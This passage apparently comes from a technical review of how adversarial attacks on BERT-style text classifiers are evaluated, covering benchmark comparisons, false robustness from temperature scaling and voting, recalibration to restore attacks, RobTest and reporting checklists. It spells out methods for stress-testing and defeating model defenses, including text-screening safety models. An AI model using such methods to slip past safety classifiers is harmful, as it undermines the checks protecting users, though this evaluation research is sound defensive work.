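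Wang and Lin left out chatbot-style language models because Llama-3-8B and Phi-3 classified unaltered texts less accurately than the smaller models did. That reason does not apply to the much stronger models available now. Both benchmarks test small classifiers against attacks published by 2020.

### Reading the two benchmarks side by side

The two sets of accuracies can't go in one table because the benchmarks share no dataset and their attack settings differ. Wang and Lin ran TextFooler and TextBugger with TextAttack's default settings. The default TextFooler recipe closely matches the 2021 limits on synonyms and similarity, but it doesn't limit queries or the share of words changed. It also exempts short texts from the similarity test, which matters more for MR and SST-2 than for AG News and IMDB.

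The missing limit on changed words could matter a good deal. An attack usually has to change more words to flip a defended model's label than an undefended model's. A 30% limit makes some of those attacks fail, so it helps defended models more, and the same defense would look better under the 2021 limits than under the defaults.

"TextBugger" also refers to two different attacks. In the 2021 benchmark, it uses up to 50 synonyms per word and averages 321 queries against undefended BERT on AG News, almost the same as TextFooler. With its default settings, it uses about half as many queries as TextFooler on SST-2 and MR and lowers accuracy far less. On SST-2, BERT keeps 28.1% accuracy, compared with 6.6% under TextFooler.

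The order of the defenses that appear in both papers also changes, so comparing only their rankings isn't reliable either. Under TextFooler, Li and colleagues rank FreeLB above TA-VAT and PGD-K on both of their datasets. For BERT on MR, Wang and Lin rank PGD first of the three and FreeLB last.

The FreeLB they ran is also closer to FreeLB++ than its name suggests. They used TextDefender's default settings of five steps of length 0.03, a starting disturbance of 0.05 and a maximum size of 1. If these work as their names imply, the disturbance can't exceed 5 × 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.20, so the maximum has no effect. According to Li and colleagues, a maximum of 1 is equivalent to having no maximum, and removing the maximum is the main change in FreeLB++. The remaining difference is the number of steps. Nobody has tested the 30-step version, which did best in the first benchmark, under the conditions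 of the second.

Running FreeLB++ and TTSO on AG News under the 2021 limits would show whether TTSO's temperature training beats FreeLB++, the earlier winner, or only benefits from a different setup. The experiment would be small, with two defenses, three attacks and 1,000 texts.

### Later papers and the 2021 limits

Some later papers have kept the limits. *DiffuseDef* (2024), which removes noise from the model's internal representation of a text in several steps, uses a USE similarity threshold of 0.84, 50 synonyms per word and the same limits on words changed for AG News and IMDB. It adds a limit of 20% for QNLI, a dataset of paired questions and sentences. Its results are therefore much easier to compare with the 2021 table than most papers' results are.

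But *DiffuseDef* counts tokens, the pieces into which BERT splits text, while Li and colleagues count words. An average IMDB review has 312 tokens, so the query limit rises from about 10,400 to 15,600. The change hardly matters for a greedy attack like TextFooler, which never comes close to either limit, but it would give a genetic algorithm 50% more queries.

Other papers use their own settings. *MaskPure* (2024), which hides random words and fills them in again before classifying the text, tests TextFooler with either 50 or 12 synonyms per word. Under attack, undefended BERT is 16.5% accurate on AG News with 50 synonyms and 29.5% with 12. On IMDB, it is 0.9% and 5.3% accurate. Using 12 synonyms instead of 50 raises undefended accuracy on AG News by 13 points, about as much as FreeLB gained over plain BERT in the 2021 benchmark.

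*MaskPure* keeps 84.0% accuracy on AG News against the stronger version, far above FreeLB++'s 51.5%. The two undefended baselines are close (16.5% and 19.1%), so the attacks were probably of similar strength on plain BERT. But *MaskPure* randomly changes the text before classifying it, which can disrupt the attack's search. The paper used only 100 IMDB reviews, so its results on that dataset have a margin of error of up to 10 points on each side.

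Its practice of generating new adversarial texts for every defended model is worth copying. Some evaluations reuse one fixed set, but texts made to fool an undefended model are a much easier test for a defended one, because the attacker hasn't had a chance to respond to the defense.

By 2025, some papers were testing more attacks on other tasks. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) tests defenses for detectors of machine-written text, including RanMASK and TAVAT, against 16 attacks. The success rate of one attack, A2T, ranges from 5.1% to 54.6% depending on the defense. These results can help a reader choose a detector, but they don't show how RanMASK compares with FreeLB++ on news topics.

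*RTD-Guard* (2026) restricts the defender instead. It detects altered texts rather than classifying them correctly, and assumes an attacker who sees the model's confidence scores and uses attacks such as TextFooler, PWWS or BAE. The detector cannot train on adversarial examples and can run the victim model only a few times per text, which rules out methods that need more queries for longer texts. ADA would fail the first condition because it trains on adversarial examples.

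## Checking that a defense has not merely confused the attack's search

TextFooler and other score-based attacks choose each change by how far it lowers the probability of the correct label. If that probability barely moves, the attack can fail on a text that has many adversarial examples. This could explain some or all of the lead that temperature training had in Wang and Lin's benchmark.

### How temperature hides the signal

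A classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(l_i / T)

Here l_c is the logit of label c, the sum runs over all labels, and T is the temperature, normally 1. A low temperature pushes the largest probability toward 1, and a high one pushes all the probabilities toward equality. Neither changes which label has the highest probability, so the model's predictions stay the same.

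With two labels, only the gap between the logits matters, and the probability of the correct label is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T)). The table applies this formula to the invented probabilities for the Philip Glass review, whose correct label is negative.

| Text | Gap | T = 1 | T = 0.01 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.50000055 |
| "Omit" for "skip" | 1.10 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50000027 |
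| "Forgo" for "skip" | 0.75 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.50000019 |
| "Forgo" and "films" | −0.20 | 0.45 | 0.000000002 | 0.49999995 |

At T = 0.01, the first three probabilities differ from 1 by less than 10⁻³², and a computer stores them all as exactly 1. TextFooler keeps a swap only if it lowers the probability, so it discards "forgo". It can now succeed only if a single swap flips the label, so it fails unless "films" is enough on its own, even though the text with both swaps fools the model at every temperature.

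In this example, the damage comes entirely from rounding. A smaller gap gives a smaller probability at any temperature, so with unlimited precision TextFooler would make the same choices at T = 0.01 as at T = 1. With three or more labels, temperature can also change which substitute looks best. At T = 1,000,000, the attacker can still tell large effects from small ones, because the usual 32-bit format stores numbers just above 0.5 in steps of about 0.00000006, which here corresponds to a gap of 0.24.

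Rounding also causes trouble outside text. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examines image classifiers for marked ballots. The classifiers' outputs often round to exactly [1, 0] or [0, 1]. The gradients that guide the attack then become zero, so the models look more robust than they are. A loss function that scores the attack's progress differently overcomes the problem.

### Votes in place of averaged scores

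SAFER and RanMASK, which combine the model's results on many random variants of a text, can hide an attack's progress in another way. Suppose a swap lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.60 in each of 100 variants. The average probability falls by 0.35, but the vote is still 100 to 0, so an attacker who sees only the vote cannot tell that the swap helped.

This is why Li and colleagues averaged the outputs in their main benchmark. They also repeated the TextFooler attack on AG News with votes:

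| Defense | Clean accuracy (%) | Under attack, averaged (%) | Under attack, votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 94.5 | 21.5 | 68.6 |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 91.7 | 37.9 | 47.9 |

When RanMASK masks 5% of the words and averages its outputs, it is barely better than undefended BERT, which keeps 19.1% accuracy. When it uses votes instead, it beats every defense in the main benchmark, including FreeLB++ at 51.5%. Voting helps least when 90% of the words are masked, probably because the variants differ so much that their votes split, and the attacker can still learn something from a split vote. Li and colleagues note that the vote is close to unanimous when the variants are nearly identical.

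In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) found the same effect with a different defense, RSMI, which adds random noise inside the network, hides the words that most influence the answer, and combines several runs. Combining the runs by vote instead of by average raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB from 56.4% to 77.2%. Across BERT and RoBERTa on three datasets, the gain was between 8.5 and 22.4 points. They used averages in their main tests to keep the comparison with other defenses fair.

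Averaging doesn't fully solve the problem, because the noise changes from run to run. Moon and colleagues reclassified 1,000 times the texts that had fooled RSMI, and the model got most of them right each time. An evaluator who counts one wrong answer as a successful attack will therefore report a lower accuracy than one who requires the text to fool the model repeatedly.

Li and colleagues recommend averaging outputs to show that a new defense works, although they expect voting to help in practice. Averaging suits comparisons between defenses, but it doesn't test the system that a user of a voting defense would run. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) reports that, for image classifiers, majority votes across several networks are more robust than summed logits, and it proposes attacks designed for voting. A strong attack on the voting version would measure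 robustness in practice better than replacing the votes with averages.

### Robustness from rescaling alone

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested how much apparent robustness a model can gain from its probabilities alone. When a calibrated model gives its answer a probability of 80%, it is right about 80% of the time; a miscalibrated model is too sure or not sure enough. The researchers ran BAE, TextFooler, PWWS and DeepWordBug with TextAttack's default settings against the base versions of DeBERTa, RoBERTa and BERT. The datasets for this part were MR, AG News and a collection of tweets, each labeled with one of six emotions.

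They first took a normally trained DeBERTa model and lowered the temperature of its outputs. Its clean accuracy on MR stayed at 88.96% because its predictions didn't change, but its accuracy rose from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler and from 20.1% to 65.6% under DeepWordBug. Under BAE it rose only about six points. On AG News, the same change raised the undefended model's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%, higher than any defense achieved in Li and colleagues' benchmark, although the models and attack settings differ. On the emotion dataset the rise was smaller, from 5.8% to 16.6%.

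Raising the temperature instead, until average confidence on MR was 50.00007%, increased accuracy under TextFooler by only three points. This fits the arithmetic above, since a coarse signal helps the attacker more than no signal. On AG News, however, the same change increased accuracy by 27.5 points.

Raina and colleagues also compared how TextFooler ranked the words of each text for the original model and for the overconfident one. The average rank correlation was 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

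A developer can cause this problem by accident. Raina and colleagues noticed it while testing DDi-AT, an adversarial training method from computer vision that they adapted to text. Models trained with it gave their answers an average probability of 99.97%. The cause was gradient normalization, which scales every training update to the same length. Gradient clipping, which is more common and shortens only the updates that are too long, left confidence at about 97%. Adding normalization to ordinary training, with no defense, raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack to 47.2%.

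### Recovering the attack

To undo the effect, Raina and colleagues recalibrated the outputs before attacking:

1. Take a validation set of labeled, unaltered texts and find the temperature that gives their correct labels the highest probability overall. Formally, this minimizes the sum of −log P(correct label).
2. Divide the model's logits by that temperature and run the attack on the rescaled model.
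3. Test the resulting texts on the original model.

The third step works because temperature scaling never changes the label. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) makes the same point about models that screen text for safety. If two paraphrases get different labels before scaling, they still get different labels afterward, as long as the cutoff stays at 0.5.

The table gives DeBERTa's accuracy on MR, in percent, before and after recalibration.

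| Model | TextFooler, before | TextFooler, after | PWWS, before | PWWS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.82 | 17.80 | 20.42 | 20.46 |
| Ordinary training, outputs made overconfident | 54.35 | 17.82 | 59.29 | 20.45 |
| Gradient normalization only | 47.22 | 18.79 | 53.03 | 21.36 |
| DDi-AT | 56.54 | 18.36 | 61.07 | 23.08 |
| PGD-K | 19.92 | 19.90 | 26.70 | 26.74 |
| PGD-K with gradient normalization | 58.02 | 17.73 | 64.45 | 25.20 |
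| FreeLB | 19.51 | 19.50 | 24.55 | 24.35 |

After recalibration, the overconfident models lose nearly all of their apparent gain. Gradient normalization seems to triple PGD-K's accuracy under TextFooler, but the recalibrated model is slightly worse than plain PGD-K. Without normalization, PGD-K and FreeLB hardly change, so their small gains don't come from extreme confidence.

After recalibration, ASCC with gradient normalization has the same accuracy as plain ASCC under all four attacks, to two decimal places, and the same clean accuracy. Separately trained models hardly ever match this closely, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other.

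An evaluator who tunes a defense without recalibrating the model can choose the worst settings. Raina and colleagues varied the number of steps that DDi-AT uses to find each training perturbation. With three, five and seven steps, accuracy under the PWWS attack appeared to be 61.1%, 55.5% and 40.1%. After recalibration, it was 23.1%, 31.1% and 31.2%.

Simple recalibration failed on the model with flattened outputs. Its average confidence stayed at 50.00%, so the fitting program had barely moved the temperature. Raina and colleagues therefore searched directly for the temperature at which the attack lowers accuracy most. They ran DeepWordBug on the validation set at T = 1 and T = 10 to choose the direction of the search, then used Brent's method, which finds the lowest point of a curve without needing its slope. This brought accuracy under TextFooler back down to 17.8%. The search takes up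 to ten steps, each requiring a new attack on the validation texts, so it takes far more computation than fitting one number to unaltered texts. An outside attacker would also have to send many similar queries, which a service might notice.

Platt scaling, a more flexible way to recalibrate, was unstable. It left the overconfident model at 34.6% under TextFooler, with a standard deviation of 17.9 points. It sometimes made a model look more robust than before, so temperature scaling is the better choice for this check.

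### What high-temperature training adds

Raina and colleagues then tried using temperature as a real defense. Dividing the logits by 200 in the softmax during training forces the network to push them much further apart to get a low training error. An attacker then has to close a wider gap, but the model also becomes extremely overconfident when run at the normal temperature.

On MR, DeBERTa trained at T = 200 had 56.6% accuracy under TextFooler before recalibration and 26.8% after. The comparable model trained at T = 1 had 18.8% after recalibration. High-temperature training therefore gained about 8 points, and the other 30 points came from confusing the attack. After recalibration, the gains were 3 points under BAE, 10 under PWWS and 14 under DeepWordBug, while clean accuracy fell by one point.

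The gain depends on the dataset. On the emotion tweets, training at T = 20 raised accuracy under TextFooler by less than a point. On the full AG News training set, it lowered accuracy from 29.5% to 23.5%, but with only 10,000 training texts it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 38.3%. Raina and colleagues do not explain this difference.

These results bear directly on the benchmark by Wang and Lin, whose TTSO is this training method at T = 10. They cite Raina and colleagues and credit TTSO's success to correcting miscalibration, but they describe no recalibration before their attacks. Both groups tested T = 10 on MR with TextFooler:

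| Model | Wang and Lin, undefended → T = 10 (%) | Raina and colleagues, undefended → T = 10, recalibrated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.9 → 35.3 | 21.0 → 25.9 |
| RoBERTa | 6.8 → 42.4 | 17.0 → 22.0 |
| DeBERTa | 9.9 → 47.8 | 18.8 → 23.2 |

The gain is 31 to 38 points without recalibration and about 5 with it. The comparison is imperfect because the training differed, and even undefended BERT scores 3.9% in one study and 21.0% in the other. That gap has no obvious cause, since both groups used the same dataset and the toolkit's default attack. If Wang and Lin also divided the logits by 10 when testing, their outputs would be no more extreme than usual, but they describe temperature only as part of training. Until someone recalibrates their models, most of the lead of TTSO and its variant TTSO++ is in doubt.

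Their query counts also suggest this. Against DeBERTa on MR, TextBugger averaged 48 queries with no defense, 53 with adversarial label smoothing and 118 with TTSO. Greater robustness alone doesn't easily explain the jump to 118. One guess is that it comes from how TextBugger limits changes to the text. TextBugger compares each candidate with the original, so every swap it keeps uses up some of the permitted difference, and later candidates often fail the similarity test before the attack queries the model with them. A search that never finds an improvement keeps no swaps, so more candidates pass the test and are sent to the model.

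For images, *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports very large gains against gradient-based attacks from training at high temperature. Saturated outputs disrupt these attacks, so the gains would need to be confirmed by testing after recalibration or with an attack that doesn't use gradients.

### What an evaluator should run

Raina and colleagues recommend recalibration in every robustness evaluation. It adds only one fitted number and a second attack run, but it detects just one way of confusing an attack. A fuller check has five parts.

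1. **Report the model's confidence.** Give the average probability of the predicted label on unaltered and altered texts, next to the undefended model's figures. Ordinary DeBERTa on MR averaged 97.1% on unaltered texts and 86.0% on altered ones, while the overconfident version averaged 99.98% and 99.95%. Values near 100%, or near an equal split between the labels, are a warning if they barely differ between the two sets. Confidence alone doesn't show how much of the robustness is false.

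2. **Recalibrate and rerun the same attack.** First check that the average confidence has moved into a normal range, and use the temperature search if it hasn't. A fall in accuracy shows how much of the apparent robustness came from the scale of the outputs. If accuracy doesn't fall, the defense may still confuse the attack in another way, such as voting or random noise. This step needs the logits, because nobody can recover a gap from a probability that the computer has already rounded to 1.

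3. **For a defense that votes, attack its averaged outputs.** Then test the resulting texts on the voting version. Recalibration can't help here, since a temperature can't restore what a unanimous vote has discarded. The averaged and voting versions sometimes give different labels, so some texts will fool only one of them. The result is therefore an upper limit on the voting model's accuracy against a better attack.

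4. **Run an attack that uses only labels.** Extreme probabilities can't mislead it. It should have the same similarity constraints and query budget for the defended and undefended models, and the report should compare how much of each text it had to change. If it fools both models with equally small changes, the defense has added little. If it fails, the reason may be a weak search. Neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and Lin ran such an attack on their defended models.

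5. **Transfer adversarial examples from an undefended model.** This needs no scores from the defended model, but it can miss most of the weakness. TextFooler's examples for ordinary DeBERTa left DDi-AT with 52.5% accuracy, far above the 18.4% that recalibration revealed.

The transfer test is most useful as a warning. An attack aimed directly at a model should normally do more damage than adversarial examples transferred from another model. For DDi-AT, the transferred examples did more damage than the direct attack for three of the four attack methods, which suggests that something was interfering with the direct search. For the model trained at T = 200, the recalibrated direct attack did more damage, as expected, leaving 26.8% accuracy compared with 46.9% for the transferred examples.

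The evaluator can then count a text as correctly classified only if it survives every attack. A service that returns only votes or rounded probabilities does make score-based attacks harder, since an outside attacker may be unable to recalibrate its outputs. It is reasonable to report that benefit, but in a separate column that states the attacker's access, because the benefit would disappear if the logits leaked or the attacker switched to a good label-only method.

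## Reporting an evaluation so that others can repeat it

To repeat a test in which an attack succeeded 80% of the time, a reader needs the exact model, texts, thresholds and rules for counting successes. Researchers have tried to standardize these with rules for comparing attacks, shared software and a fixed protocol for testing models.

Morris and colleagues traced TextFooler's lead over GeneticAttack to looser constraints and asked researchers to keep new search methods separate from new constraints. The TextAttack toolkit's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends constraint thresholds derived from human ratings.

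That advice takes some effort to follow because TFAdjusted, the version of TextFooler with human-calibrated thresholds, is not among the 24 recipes that TextAttack lists. It is in a separate repository, which according to Ecosyste.ms also holds the survey results. A user who selects TextFooler in the toolkit gets the loose original thresholds.

The toolkit's most useful feature for reporting is printing an attack's settings. Morris and colleagues copied the printouts into the appendix of their paper, and any researcher can do the same. A printout gives the search method and its ranking rule, the number of candidates per word, and each constraint with its threshold, metric and reference text. It doesn't include the victim model, the texts or the formula for the success rate.

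OpenAttack, a rival toolkit, packages 15 attacks, including some that rewrite whole sentences. Its developers thought attacks differed too much to share one structure, so they left the structure of each attack fairly free and shared only common components. This makes unusual attacks easier to include, but it is probably harder to hold the constraints fixed while changing the search. OpenAttack also lets a user apply the same quality score as a constraint and as a final measure, which makes the evaluation circular. Morris and colleagues' 0% rate of grammatical errors for TFAdjusted is circular in the same way.

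### RobTest

In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) start from the needs of someone who wants to know how robust a model is. They object that researchers often test with a single attack, take their settings from the contest between attacks and defenses, and filter every kind of altered text with the same similarity threshold. A sentence with two typos may fail such a filter even though people write and understand such sentences every day.

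Their toolkit, RobTest, covers eight kinds of change. Three alter characters (typos, look-alike characters and misspellings that sound right) and three alter words (synonyms, substitutes from a masked language model and changes of word form, such as "watched" for "watch"). The other two change the sentence's structure or add an irrelevant sentence at the end. An evaluation runs as follows:

1. Pick a degree of change. For words, this is the share of words altered. For deliberate character attacks, it is the number of character edits divided by the length of the text, and for sentences it is one minus the cosine similarity.
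2. Make at least 100 altered versions of each text at that degree. A rule-based attack ignores the model's outputs, while a score-based attack uses them to find important words and alters those.
3. Calculate the average score, which is the share of versions that the model classifies correctly, and the worst-case score, which is the share of texts for which it gets every version right. A review with 95 correct versions out of 100 adds 0.95 to the first total and nothing to the second.
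4. Repeat at other degrees and combine the scores.

The combined score is a weighted average:

V₁ = θ₁, and Vₜ = βVₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ

Here θ₁ is the score at the highest degree of change, and the last θ is the score at the lowest. With β = 0.5, the value Chen and colleagues use, the lowest degree gets half the weight and the next lowest gets a quarter. They advise a smaller β for high-stakes uses, to emphasize heavily altered texts. But the lowest degree has a weight of 1 − β, so a smaller β emphasizes lightly altered texts, and a user who wants to emphasize heavily altered ones needs a larger β.

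The table shows their results for deliberate typos against RoBERTa on 1,000 SST-2 sentences. The model's accuracy on the unaltered sentences was 95.3%. The bottom row is the share of successful attacks that human annotators judged valid. An attack was valid if the altered text kept its label and the part of its meaning that determines the label.

| Measure (%) | Degree 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Combined score |
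|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, average | 90.1 | 84.5 | 65.5 | 56.9 | 82.7 |
| Rule-based, worst case | 35.5 | 13.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 21.4 |
| Score-based, average | 71.7 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 48.9 | 63.8 |
| Score-based, worst case | 66.3 | 45.0 | 18.8 | 7.3 | 49.8 |
| Valid successes | 96 | 94 | 26 | 6 | – |

At the lowest degree, a user who makes a few random typos usually gets the right answer, but an attacker who tries 100 random versions fools the model on about two thirds of the sentences. The score-based attack does less damage in the worst case, probably because it changes only the important words and so has fewer versions to choose from. The worst-case score also falls as the number of versions rises, so "at least 100" versions is too vague for anyone repeating the test.

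Weighting by degree works for typos, since nearly all the mildest successful attacks are valid. It works much less well for word substitution. When the attack changed 5% of the words, annotators judged only 44% of the successful attacks with synonyms valid, and 46% of those with substitutes from a language model. When it changed 50%, the figures were 14% and 20%. Each figure comes from only 50 examples, but the pattern is clear. For synonyms, half of the combined score's weight goes to a level where most successful attacks are invalid. A milder level isn't possible in a 20-word sentence, where 5% is a single word.

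Chen and colleagues call their weighting approximate and suggest using the human validity rates as weights, which would deal with this problem. They also found that the degree of change tracked human judgments better than USE similarity, grammar checks or a language model's estimate of fluency. That is a good argument against applying one threshold to both typos and synonyms, but a weaker one against a threshold calibrated on synonyms alone.

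### What a shared toolkit leaves open

Two groups that use the same toolkit avoid many accidental differences because they run the same code for ranking words, fetching synonyms and checking constraints. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) credits TextAttack and OpenAttack, among others, with "enabling reproducible comparisons". But TextAttack's developers warn against comparing its recipes directly. TextAttack's comments on TextFooler's word threshold and missing division by pi also show that a recipe can differ from the attack it copies.

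Results also depend on the version. TextAttack's *Releases* page lists several changes that affect published numbers:

- Version 0.2.15 fixed a bug that made the average query count too low. It changed TextBugger's default settings and corrected an error that made the component behind BAE pick the least likely words first.
- Version 0.3.7 changed the faster GeneticAttack recipe to match its paper. It also made greedy search use fewer queries when the attack may not change some of the words.

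A query count from before 0.2.15 may therefore be too low, and one from before 0.3.7 may include queries that the current version would avoid. If the BAE bug already existed when Morris and colleagues reran that attack in 2020, it could account for part of the unexplained gap between their results and the original ones. The notes don't give the date the bug first appeared.

Reporting the toolkit's version number may not be enough to make an evaluation repeatable, because the toolkit downloads its pretrained models and dataset samples separately. The default settings in the examples are also poor guides for running an evaluation. One OpenAttack example attacks the first 20 sentences of a training set, and several TextAttack commands use 10 texts. With a sample of 20 and a success rate of 85%, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way.

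Wang and Lin chose TextFooler and TextBugger partly because the toolkits offered little else. They wrote in 2025 that TextAttack covered only attacks developed before 2021 and OpenAttack only attacks up to 2020. This was slightly inaccurate, because TextAttack already had a recipe for A2T, from 2021. The current version adds LEAP (2023) and Bad Characters (2021), which uses invisible or look-alike characters. Those two and A2T are its only recipes based on papers published after 2020.

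TextAttack is active again. Its repository had no changes between July 2024 and at least April 2025 and had 72 open issues, according to Ecosyste.ms, but version 0.3.11 came out in August 2026. Morris and colleagues still describe the toolkit as being in an "alpha" stage. OpenAttack looks dormant. Its last change was in July 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms. Its last release was in September 2021, and it had 18 open issues in March 2025, according to RepositoryStats' *thunlp / OpenAttack*. An unmaintained toolkit can still give repeatable results if a researcher records the version of every library it depends on, but nobody is likely to fix its errors.

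### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs to repeat an evaluation or convert its numbers. The last column gives example entries for an invented attack on BERT.

| Item | Reason | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Victim checkpoint | Models with the same name differ, and the training seed alone can change robustness | BERT (base, uncased), trained on MR with seed 13, weights released, 906 of 1,066 test texts correct |
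| Data sample and seed | Different texts give different rates, and a selection rule can make them easier | All 1,066 MR test texts at full length, so no sampling seed |
| Transformation and synonym source | These decide which substitutes the attack can try | Up to 50 counter-fitted neighbors per word, stop-word list released |
| Every threshold, with its scale and reference text | 0.84 is a different limit as a cosine and as an angular similarity, and comparing with the current text allows drift | Word cosine at least 0.8; USE cosine at least 0.9 between the whole altered text and the original, for texts of any length |
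| Word ranking | Early swaps use up the permitted change | By deletion, once, for changeable words only |
| Budget and counting rule | A low cap flatters the model, and averages may leave out failures | At most 500 distinct texts per input, including ranking; average 41 per success and 58 per attack |
| Metric denominators | The same results give several success rates | 145 of 906 flipped: 16.0% success, 71.4% accuracy under attack |
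| Toolkit version | Defaults and bug fixes change results | TextAttack 0.3.11, with the printed attack in the appendix and encoder files released |
| Human validity check | Texts that pass the thresholds may still change their meaning | Three judges rated all 145 successes, and 90 averaged at least 4 out of 5 for preserved meaning |
| Released outputs | Others can apply their own metrics without running the attack | Original and final texts, probabilities and query counts for all 906 attacks, including failures |

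A reader can calculate from these entries that the success rate over all texts is 145 / 1,066 = 13.6% and the rate for valid examples is 90 / 906 = 9.9%. The release should include the failed attacks because anyone comparing two attacks on the same texts needs to know where each one failed. If the victim is a defended model, the report should also give the result after recalibration.

Whether a query count includes repeats matters most for searches that revisit texts. In their paper on the toolkit, Morris and colleagues note that storing the model's answers makes GeneticAttack five times as fast. If model queries take up most of the running time, roughly four out of five of its queries are repeats, and including them would make the count about five times as high.

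Researchers should report two simple checks alongside the attack budget. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that a larger budget should give better attack results, and that an attack with no limits on the changes should break any defense. They doubt that the second check carries over to chatbots, where even unlimited automated attacks often fail, but it suits classifiers. They also warn that companies may change the commercial models that researchers use as judges, so anyone who replaces the human check with a language model should give its exact version and the date.

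### Two success rates for TextFooler on AG News

Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler had a success rate of 86.7% against BERT on AG News, and Morris and colleagues got 79.5% when they reran it. The table applies the items that could affect the rate.

| Item | Original | Rerun | Effect on the rerun's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim checkpoint | Jin and colleagues' BERT | TextAttack's BERT | Unknown |
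| Data sample | 1,000 texts | A different 1,000 | Up to about 3 points either way |
| Synonym source | Up to 50 counter-fitted neighbors | The same | None |
| Word threshold | 0.7 in the paper, 0.5 in the code | 0.5 | None, if the code produced the results |
| Sentence threshold | Probably 0.5 on the 1 − θ scale | Equivalent angular value | Higher if the original minimum was above 0.5, lower if it was below |
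| Word ranking | Placeholder in the code | Deletion | Unknown, probably small |
| Query budget | No cap | No cap | None |
| Denominator | Correctly classified texts | Probably the same | At most about 1 point too high |

Readers have to infer the denominator of the success rate. In the same rerun, TextFooler has a 100% success rate on 100 IMDB reviews. If the denominator were all texts, that would be possible only if BERT had classified every review correctly. The remaining possibility is that the toolkit counted as successes the texts BERT had misclassified before the attack. The AG News rate would then be about a point too high, and the true gap would be slightly larger than 7.2 points.

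Chance can't easily explain the gap either, since two samples of this size should rarely differ by more than about 3.4 points. The remaining possible causes are the victim model, the ranking, the sentence threshold and unnoticed differences in the code. Li and colleagues' benchmark, which also uses TextAttack, reports 79.6% for the same attack and dataset. If they trained their own BERT, this is a weak sign that the implementation matters more than the model. But they also capped the share of words changed, which probably lowered their rate, so the close match may be a coincidence.

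The direction of the bias is unknown for the victim model and the ranking, so this can't be settled by arithmetic alone and requires a rerun on the model and texts that Jin and colleagues released.

Other differences are easier to handle. Readers can use the clean accuracy to convert a success rate from one denominator to another, and can use released texts to recalculate similarity scores or collect new human ratings. A comparison may still hold if readers know the direction of every difference. For example, an attack almost certainly has the better search if it succeeds more often than another attack on the same model and texts, despite stricter thresholds and a smaller budget.

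A rerun is also necessary when known biases would shift the result in opposite directions, as with GeneticAttack's 24-point fall on IMDB. The rerun's stricter language-model check should have lowered the success rate, but its longer reviews should have raised it by giving the attack more words to change. The net fall doesn't show how large either effect was.

### Reporting in papers from 2025 and 2026

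Recent papers report some of these items well, although this is based on individual examples and not a systematic count. Wang and Lin name the exact checkpoints they started from, attack whole test sets, define their metrics and release their code, but they refer to TextAttack's default attack settings without giving a version number. Guo and colleagues (2026) state their query budgets and their counting rule.

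*ZeroGAR* (2026), a benchmark for models that classify connected items such as linked documents, reports that it attacks only items the model classified correctly, which gives readers the denominator. It also reports cutting texts to 256 tokens, a preprocessing detail that would be hard to guess. *PivotAttack* leaves the denominator unclear.

*RTD-Guard* tests its detector against four attacks, including TFAdjusted, and describes them all as implemented in TextAttack. TFAdjusted is not one of the packaged recipes, so a reader repeating the test has to find its separate repository. The paper also describes TFAdjusted as TextFooler with extra fluency and grammar constraints, but most of the difference comes from the higher word-similarity threshold.

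*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reran an earlier evaluation of hate-speech detectors and reproduced its main finding, that word-level attacks succeed most often. But the original researchers had selected their texts with a different detector threshold from the one in their evaluation, which probably made the texts unrealistically easy to misclassify. The sample had 120 texts, so at a success rate of 50% the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way.

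Papers vary in how far people check that altered texts are still valid. *WADBERT* (2026), on detecting malicious web requests, reports success rates, the share of text changed, USE similarity and queries, but cautions that these don't guarantee that a request still works. BERT-Attack's altered requests had average USE similarities of 0.92 and 0.97 on the two datasets, but a single wrong character can break a web request. Sending the altered requests to a test server would be a more direct check. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) supplements automatic checks with manual checks of the successful examples.

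The BeamAttack experiments use the evaluation framework of a shared task, InCrediblAE, which gives competing attacks a common test. Schwinn and colleagues also want community leaderboards and standard benchmarks in research on language models, where varying implementations and many settings make results hard to compare. A shared task can fix the victim models, texts and scoring, but each entrant still has to report its own constraints and query count.
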